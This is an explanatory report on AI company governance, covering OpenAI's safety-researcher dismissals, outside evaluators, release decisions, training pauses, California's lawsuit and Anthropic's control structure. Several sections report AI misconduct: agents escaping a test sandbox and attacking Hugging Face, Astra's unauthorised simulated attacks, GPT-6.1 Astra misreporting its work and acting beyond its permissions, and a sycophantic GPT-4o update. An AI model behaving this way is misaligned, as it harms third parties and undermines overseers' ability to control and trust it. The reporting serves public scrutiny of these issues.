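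The researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told them differ. Korbak wrote on X that managers told him in person that they were dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quoted Korbak's post and reported that Balesni's managers had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

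OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, she had asked it to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, according to Hindustan Times. It is therefore unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong. The company might have objected to how she used an email, but it has not said so publicly.

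On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety assessors, to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to publish clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

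OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the three had been fired for raising concerns and said OpenAI agreed with the letter on outside assessors and monitorability. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced the statement. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not describe the violations.

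Nobody outside the company can therefore tell which information the three supposedly mishandled, who received it, or whether OpenAI's rules clearly prohibited what they did. The source of The Information's article is also unknown. Korbak and colleagues mentioned a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board, and said that OpenAI had never raised this with them.

Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported. The timing gives his view some support, because all three had recently criticised the pace or safety of AI development in public. But hundreds of their colleagues had signed the pacing petition, and no one has reported that OpenAI dismissed any of them for it. A real breach of confidentiality and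 annoyance at the researchers' campaigning could both have influenced the decision.

OpenAI's history makes people less willing to trust its account. In April 2024 it dismissed the researchers Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI may have legal reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but it chose to make a public accusation of a breach of trust. An accusation without particulars harms the reputations of those accused and gives them nothing specific to answer.

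Employees had also complained for years that OpenAI let too many people see its secrets. Acting on those complaints would have meant restricting what researchers could discuss with outsiders. Clear written rules, which the three asked for, would let researchers know what they could safely tell an assessor and give OpenAI a better case against anyone who told more. Without such rules, even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees into silence. Korbak says this has happened, based on what colleagues told him.

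The bodies that received the letter could do little about the dismissals themselves. The Safety and Security Committee's known powers cover safeguards and releases, and the Safety Advisory Group advises the same management that dismissed the three people.

### Outside evaluators on OpenAI's terms

Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. OpenAI cannot fire them from their jobs, which should make it easier for them to report bad news. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had committed to the idea, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators this access.

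OpenAI had already tried a limited version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The two researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used company devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, which OpenAI said it had fixed. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

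On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on practice tasks. It can choose what to investigate within that run and will see intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records. METR had proposed a much broader survey. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the smaller scope in a footnote. OpenAI and METR were still negotiating a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

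Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to work secretly against their developers, whether demanding tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

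Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential supporting evidence. If Apollo learns something important by talking to an employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by Mowshowitz, quotes these terms. They make it harder for OpenAI to suppress a finding unnoticed, and in that respect they improve on the summer pilot.

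The assessors still have far less access than an employee. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, and it must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they might learn what staff worry about among themselves. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carried the NPR report, includes OpenAI's response that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

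OpenAI has a reasonable interest in keeping its model designs secret, particularly after federal agents arrested one of its engineers in October on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Anthropic also withholds model architectures from METR, though it promised the organisation employee-like access to its offices and internal tools. But the need to protect designs does not justify letting OpenAI choose which employees an assessor may meet. An employee who knows about a neglected warning may have no design secrets to reveal, and the company has an obvious motive to exclude that person.

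OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, linked the November agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments and thought they could lead to better ones, but he noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and argued that the company seemed to be retreating from it. He added that none of the four firms would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator with the access Altman described could have asked what happened to the 20 per cent, or read the emails in which staff warned that nobody was properly monitoring the tests.

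The published terms do not let an assessor delay a model or demand more computing power for safety research. Transluce will first spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It intends to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to give it information on how test results affect release decisions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes.

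## Who decided OpenAI's releases and training pauses, from GPT-4 to GPT-6.1 Astra

Since 2022, OpenAI's managers appear to have made most decisions about releases and pauses, sometimes without telling the board. Outside assessors cannot delay a model, and employees who want a delay can only ask for one.

### GPT-4 in India and the launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it to the public. Microsoft wanted to use the model in its search engine, Bing. The Deployment Safety Board, a panel with members from both companies, was supposed to review their most powerful models before either company deployed them. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors.

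In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the panel's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied his account, then confirmed that the test had gone ahead without prior review. Kokotajlo also said the panel learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, hoping to win search traffic from Google. Within days the chatbot had insulted and threatened some users, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

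OpenAI's directors learned of the missing review by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting, according to Keach Hagey's 2025 Wall Street Journal account of Altman's dismissal. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that winter that the panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Obsolete highlighted another allegation from the same reporting, that Altman falsely said the legal department had approved a release without safety testing.

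The panel was supposed to approve any test on the public in advance, but Microsoft already had the model and could run it without asking. OpenAI's directors could have complained to Microsoft or disciplined their own managers only if someone had told them about the test.

According to Toner, the directors did not hear in advance about ChatGPT either, which OpenAI's managers released on 30 November 2022. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of her successors on the board, replied in The Economist that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable defence of the launch's safety, since the underlying technology was not new, but a weaker one for not telling the directors, because the launch changed OpenAI's business and started a race among its competitors. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that executives had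 hurried the launch after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

### Testing GPT-4o in about a week

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that the Preparedness team had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks, and that OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before anyone knew the results. The Wall Street Journal later put the testing time at nine days and reported that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google. Both newspapers relied mainly on unnamed staff. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

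According to the Journal, an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. OpenAI's own assessment, published in August, rated the model's persuasiveness as borderline "medium" and its other catastrophic risks as low. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed the release of medium-rated models, so by the company's own ratings, longer testing would not have changed the decision. But the managers had set the date before they had the results. If the tests had gone badly, they would have had to cancel a public event at a few days' notice and let Google have that week's attention.

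OpenAI was willing to delay a product it thought was unready. In June 2024 it postponed GPT-4o's new voice feature by a month, partly to make the model better at refusing some requests. But its testers remained under pressure. In April 2025 Obsolete noted reports that OpenAI had dramatically cut its testing times, and that it had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, without the promised safety report.

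### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI kept retraining GPT-4o after its release. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or in distress. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May it published an unusually frank account of how it had let favourable user data outweigh its own testers' doubts.

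The sycophancy began with the way OpenAI scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning. For this update, OpenAI added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. People often prefer an answer that agrees with them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on OpenAI's main measure and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main measure counts for 70 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. If it counts for 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked helpful alone but had together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

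OpenAI then ran automated tests on the update, which went well. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares them with everyone else. Those users seemed to like it. That November, The New York Times reported that they were also more likely to come back the next day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new version before its release, said that something about the model felt slightly off.

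The testers were mostly worried about tone and style. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against two sets of good results. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their concerns but released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. By the Sunday after the launch, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

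OpenAI did not say who made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee probably had little formal role in it, because the Preparedness Framework deals with catastrophic capabilities. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks.

Nobody has shown that an investor or a finance executive pushed for the update. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI's revenue and valuation depended on keeping them. A product team that judges a model by whether people like it and return to it can therefore put commercial interests first without anyone telling it to.

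It is less certain how much harm the update did. OpenAI said the model had encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, but the full release lasted only a few days. Lawsuits over ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable people mostly concern longer periods. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, alleged that ChatGPT had coached him on suicide. He died two weeks before the update, so the update cannot have caused his death, though earlier versions of GPT-4o may have had a milder form of the same fault.

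After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve each new model's behaviour before release. It also said that problems such as deception and unreliability could block a launch even when it couldn't measure them exactly.

### How a model reaches the public in 2026

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out who decides whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities. Staff test the model and report on its abilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal chaired in 2025, reviews the reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they have chosen, decides and can accept a risk that the group wanted to avoid. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then ask for more information and reverse the decision.

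If the committee does nothing, management's decision stands. The advisory group could once bypass management more easily. Under the framework's first version, from December 2023, the group sent its recommendations to management and the board at the same time, according to Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*.

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee two weeks after it launched GPT-4o. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reported that Altman was one of the committee's four leaders and that it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was in effect helping to review his own decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI turned it into a board oversight committee without him and gave it the power to delay releases. Peters reported in The Verge that company leaders would brief the committee on safety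 tests for major models. After the 2025 restructuring, Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett told CalMatters that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

It is hard to tell whether the committee has played that role, since it has never publicly announced that it stopped a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said it had requested two delays, which is the best evidence that it does more than listen to briefings. But it is not publicly clear which models he meant, how long they were delayed, or whether managers already wanted more time. The committee might also have an effect without ever objecting, if managers expect objections and fix problems before bringing a model to it. Outsiders would see the same lack of public vetoes if the committee agreed with whatever managers proposed.

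In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and helped invent the method of training models on human preferences, joined the nonprofit board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge AI developers by results that outsiders can verify.

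Christiano can question test results that a director from finance or law might have to take on trust. He has also said publicly that developers should slow down when necessary, so it would be awkward for him to approve a release he thought reckless. If he stays off the board of OpenAI Group, he will fill the second independent seat that the attorneys general required. But he is only one member of the committee and will mostly see what employees show him.

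### The Hugging Face attack and the training pauses

The Hugging Face attack began during an OpenAI test, so nobody had submitted the models involved to the committee for release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents, programs that use a model to pursue a goal on their own, escaped from a sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that another model, which OpenAI had not released or named, also played a key part and that OpenAI later deactivated it.

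OpenAI's managers learned that their own agents were responsible about a week after the attack, and told the public on 21 July. Altman called it the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", and OpenAI paused training on the model involved, according to Forkast. In 2023 he had dismissed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development as lacking technical nuance, but he now said that OpenAI might have to pace its work to give society time to prepare.

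On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a different model that it had not yet released, might have "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of a model at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework seems to have influenced the pause, although OpenAI's managers decided what would count as adequate and whether the company had achieved it.

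Eleven days later OpenAI announced a broader pause (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, while staff strengthened its training environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. OpenAI said it did this because of the Hugging Face attack, the early findings about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff tried smaller ones and looked for more evidence that the models were behaving as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI started the large run on 28 August.

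Altman spoke for these decisions in public. In the post quoted in the forum discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, he wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reported that he told TIME the most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" and had advanced faster than the company expected. OpenAI has not publicly attributed the pause to the Safety and Security Committee. Most likely, managers chose it, perhaps after consulting directors.

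The case for a pause was strong. OpenAI had just failed to contain a model less capable than Astra, and it had reason to think Astra was better at hacking. Continuing to use the same test environments would have been hard to defend, including to customers and investors. Altman gave the TIME interview as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he admitted that the company had made "missteps", as ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) noted. A second large break-in might have damaged the share sale far more than a two-week delay.

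The pause also disrupted OpenAI less than a full stop would have. It covered one stage of training for one group of models, and outsiders learned its length only from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. It had good reasons, because the old rules were written for dangers that were then hypothetical but that OpenAI now had in its own laboratory. But this meant the managers who had to follow the rules were changing them during the crisis.

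OpenAI paused training on its most advanced models again in late September, after more incidents. Managers seem to have led that decision too.

### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company said Astra needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

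OpenAI decided to release Astra but to limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The extra safety work was meant to stop criminals from misusing the model and to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions. Selected organisations got GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

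Politis' *OpenAI's New Astra Model Triggers Tougher Safety Measures* reports that Amelia (Mia) Glaese, the vice president in charge of safety work, explained the safeguards to reporters. Under OpenAI's rules, the release decision belonged to Altman or someone he had chosen, and the committee should have received a briefing. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the committee asked for changes. The company released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning about it. That may have been enough time, since OpenAI had more evidence by then and had limited the riskiest features, but outsiders had to rely on the company's account.

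Limiting access to a model is a sensible compromise when the danger comes mainly from users. A bank's security team can use the model to find flaws in the bank's systems, while the public version refuses the same request from a stranger. Limiting access helps less when the model itself misbehaves, because that can happen during an ordinary task for an honest customer.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found some evidence of the second problem. It reported on 28 September that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so customers were using a safer product. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, but a member of the institute's team said that it had also attacked targets it described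 as real (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and could finish more demanding tasks without help, but in internal tests it was less honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

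Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its permissions and reporting on its work. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that she described a trade-off between keeping a model within bounds and stopping it from giving up lazily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but also less restrained.

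Jain gave the reasons for the cancellation, but OpenAI did not say whether she, Glaese or Altman made the final decision. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government had ordered it. Nobody reported that the Safety and Security Committee had stopped the model. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), the separate training pause in September did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, so it did not cause the cancellation.

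This is the best evidence among OpenAI's decisions that its managers will give up a product for safety. They cancelled a more capable model a day before the company's 2026 developer conference, where OpenAI has often announced new products. Jackson reported that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems at AI companies. OpenAI held the model back over its behaviour although it was better at finishing work, whereas in 2025 it had released the GPT-4o update despite doubts about its behaviour because users liked it.

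In April 2025, OpenAI's testers had only an impression to report. By September 2026, the company had better evidence, from tests for honesty and for staying within permission. It had also spent the summer dealing with agents that had exceeded their instructions, so Jain's superiors would have found her concern hard to ignore.

The cancellation cost OpenAI less than it may seem, however, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and OpenAI plans to use the cancelled model's base for further training and later versions of GPT-6. The faults would also have made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product. A company that lets an AI agent work on its accounts overnight wants a truthful list of changes, and does not want the agent contacting outside services without permission. Customers' interests and the public's were fairly close in this case, so the cancellation does not show what OpenAI would do with a model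 that customers wanted and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

Jackson thought that OpenAI had probably made the right decision but that no private company should make it. Competitors might use the delay to catch up, and OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had been slow to disclose some of the incidents. He wanted governments to assess new models and decide whether companies could release them. Officials would not profit from the decision, but they would need technical staff and would still depend on developers for access. In September 2026 no US regulator had that power, so only OpenAI's managers could have made the decision.

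### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. His office then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cyber incidents involving the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described the case as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

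Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without enough safeguards, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. He blamed the attack on a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint also covers other intrusions, including one into Australian government websites in June 2026, and alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's own systems.

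Bonta counts at least 80 incidents. According to International Business Times UK, these are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of its agents during tests, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is a poor measure of how careless OpenAI was, because a company that looks harder for problems will report more of them. It does make it harder to treat the Hugging Face attack as an isolated case of bad luck.

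The lawsuit names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If this is true, OpenAI withheld information from one of the two state officials supposed to supervise its nonprofit.

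OpenAI disputes the allegations. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that he said every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work with the attorney general. Other labs have disclosed similar incidents, which weakens the claim that OpenAI's culture was unusually bad but would not excuse OpenAI if it misled people about its own tests.

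Bonta's two claims rest on general state law and apparently not on the October 2025 memorandum, his office's settlement with OpenAI. One claim is for unfair or deceptive business practices under the Unfair Competition Law, and the other is for creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger or disturbance that affects many people. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) pointed out the connection to the memorandum when the investigation began, but press accounts of the complaint describe no allegation that OpenAI broke it.

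Bonta may have chosen consumer law over the memorandum for practical reasons. The attack happened in an internal test, where the committee's authority is uncertain. To win under the memorandum, he might have had to show that the committee lacked the access or authority OpenAI had promised it. Under consumer law, he can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. But a case on those grounds may never establish whether the committee knew about the tests or could have stopped them.

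Bonta wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A judge could count many more, for instance by treating each misled customer as a separate violation. The testing order matters more than the penalties because it could give someone outside OpenAI a say over how the company tests its models.

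California also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI investment had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, and that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for half of the $366 billion in AI venture capital that California attracted in 2026. Bonta still sued four months after the attack, and no court has yet ruled on his claims.

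## Anthropic's trust, its founders and its public shareholders

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders worked at OpenAI before starting a competitor that divides control differently. They gave a group of outsiders the right to choose most of the board, and later gave themselves most of the remaining votes.

### Leaving OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president for research and wrote most of the OpenAI Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. He and his colleagues left at the end of 2020 and in early 2021. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that they had disagreed with OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's first $1 billion investment. But Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he hadn't objected to the Microsoft deal or to selling products, and that the disagreement was about how to do these things.

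The two accounts are compatible, since a person can want a company to take outside money and still distrust the people who will decide how to use it. But Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he has an interest in how people remember the split.

Anthropic's founders chose a different structure from that of OpenAI, which they had left. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider investors' interests, which OpenAI's old nonprofit board did not have to do. In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so the trust was not a response to that crisis.

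During the crisis, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. That answer was reasonable in 2023, when the trust was new, but it became less convincing as the trust gained the right to choose most of the directors.

### The trustees

The trust has five seats. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, trustees serve for a year at a time and elect their own successors, so shareholders do not choose them. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but no shares. They often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety.

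A trustee therefore gains nothing if a risky model raises the share price. But trustees can depend on the company in other ways. In August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. No one has reported that he did anything improper as a trustee. Still, the remaining trustees now know that Anthropic might offer them a job, which gives them a reason to avoid displeasing its managers.

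By late October the trust had four members. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

None of them made his career in AI safety research. Before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, a professor who teaches business ethics, wrote in an online forum that the trustees seemed well qualified to judge foreign policy and economic disruption, but less qualified to judge whether people could lose control of AI. He also quoted an earlier critic's worry that the trust had lost its two AI safety experts and was appointing directors from other fields. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the trust looks like a body for good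 governance rather than AI safety.

One reply is that trustees choose directors and do not review test results themselves. Someone who has run a central bank may be better than a researcher at recognising when a chief executive is evading questions. Bernanke also endorsed a book that warns of human extinction from AI, so he presumably takes the danger seriously. But a trustee who cannot follow a technical dispute will struggle to tell whether the directors have handled it well. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have, which makes the lack of it harder to defend.

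### A majority that lasted less than six weeks

The number of directors the trust could choose was to rise in steps that depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised, reaching a majority by September 2027 at the latest.

On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that the trust's appointees now formed a majority. On 22 May Jay Kreps, an earlier trust appointee, stepped down. That left six directors, and Kingston counted three of them as trust appointees. He had seen no timetable for replacing Kreps.

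It is unclear who made up the majority in April. Anthropic had said that the trust appointed Kreps, Narasimhan and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, but had not named a fourth appointee. Kingston first assumed it was Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had joined the board in February. He later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. If so, the trust's majority included a founder, and the trust would have had to replace her before it could rely on four votes against the founders.

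Anthropic still beat its own deadline by more than a year, and careful trustees may take a long time to find directors who understand both the technology and a very large business. But a slow search is harmful when control of the board depends on one empty seat. With three directors on each side, a vote to dismiss the chief executive would fail.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic sent US regulators a confidential draft of its listing documents on 1 June 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced that day. It made the filing public on 26 October and, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), published an amended version on 2 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock. In the table, "general matters" means most shareholder votes, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

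| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Voting rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders | Full | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
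| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board, with no vote on general matters |

Anthropic's Class N shares have almost no votes, unlike OpenAI's shares of the same name, which give its Foundation control of the board. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, are Anthropic's two largest suppliers of money and chips, and they hold most of its Class N shares. After the listing Amazon owned 1.92 billion and Alphabet 1.79 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Their stakes were worth about $308 billion in total at the offering price, but neither company could use them to vote for directors. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes, but these come out of the 49.9 per cent that all Class A holders share.

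Class F was new. Before 2026, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes, and outside investment had diluted their stakes so much that ordinary shareholders could easily have outvoted them. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, since each has one vote on how to use it. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but has no vote in the group.

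If the founders cannot reach a majority, Class F's votes are divided in the same proportion as the other shareholders' votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split evenly over a shareholder proposal. If 60 per cent of Class A votes favour the proposal, about 30 of Class F's 50.1 percentage points count for it and 20 against. The proposal passes, as it would have if Class F did not exist. The founders' control therefore depends on their staying united, which they have largely done since they left OpenAI.

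The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* calculates that these shares give each founder 1.6 per cent of the total vote, or about 11 per cent for all seven. When the founders all agree, they control roughly 61 per cent of the vote on general matters.

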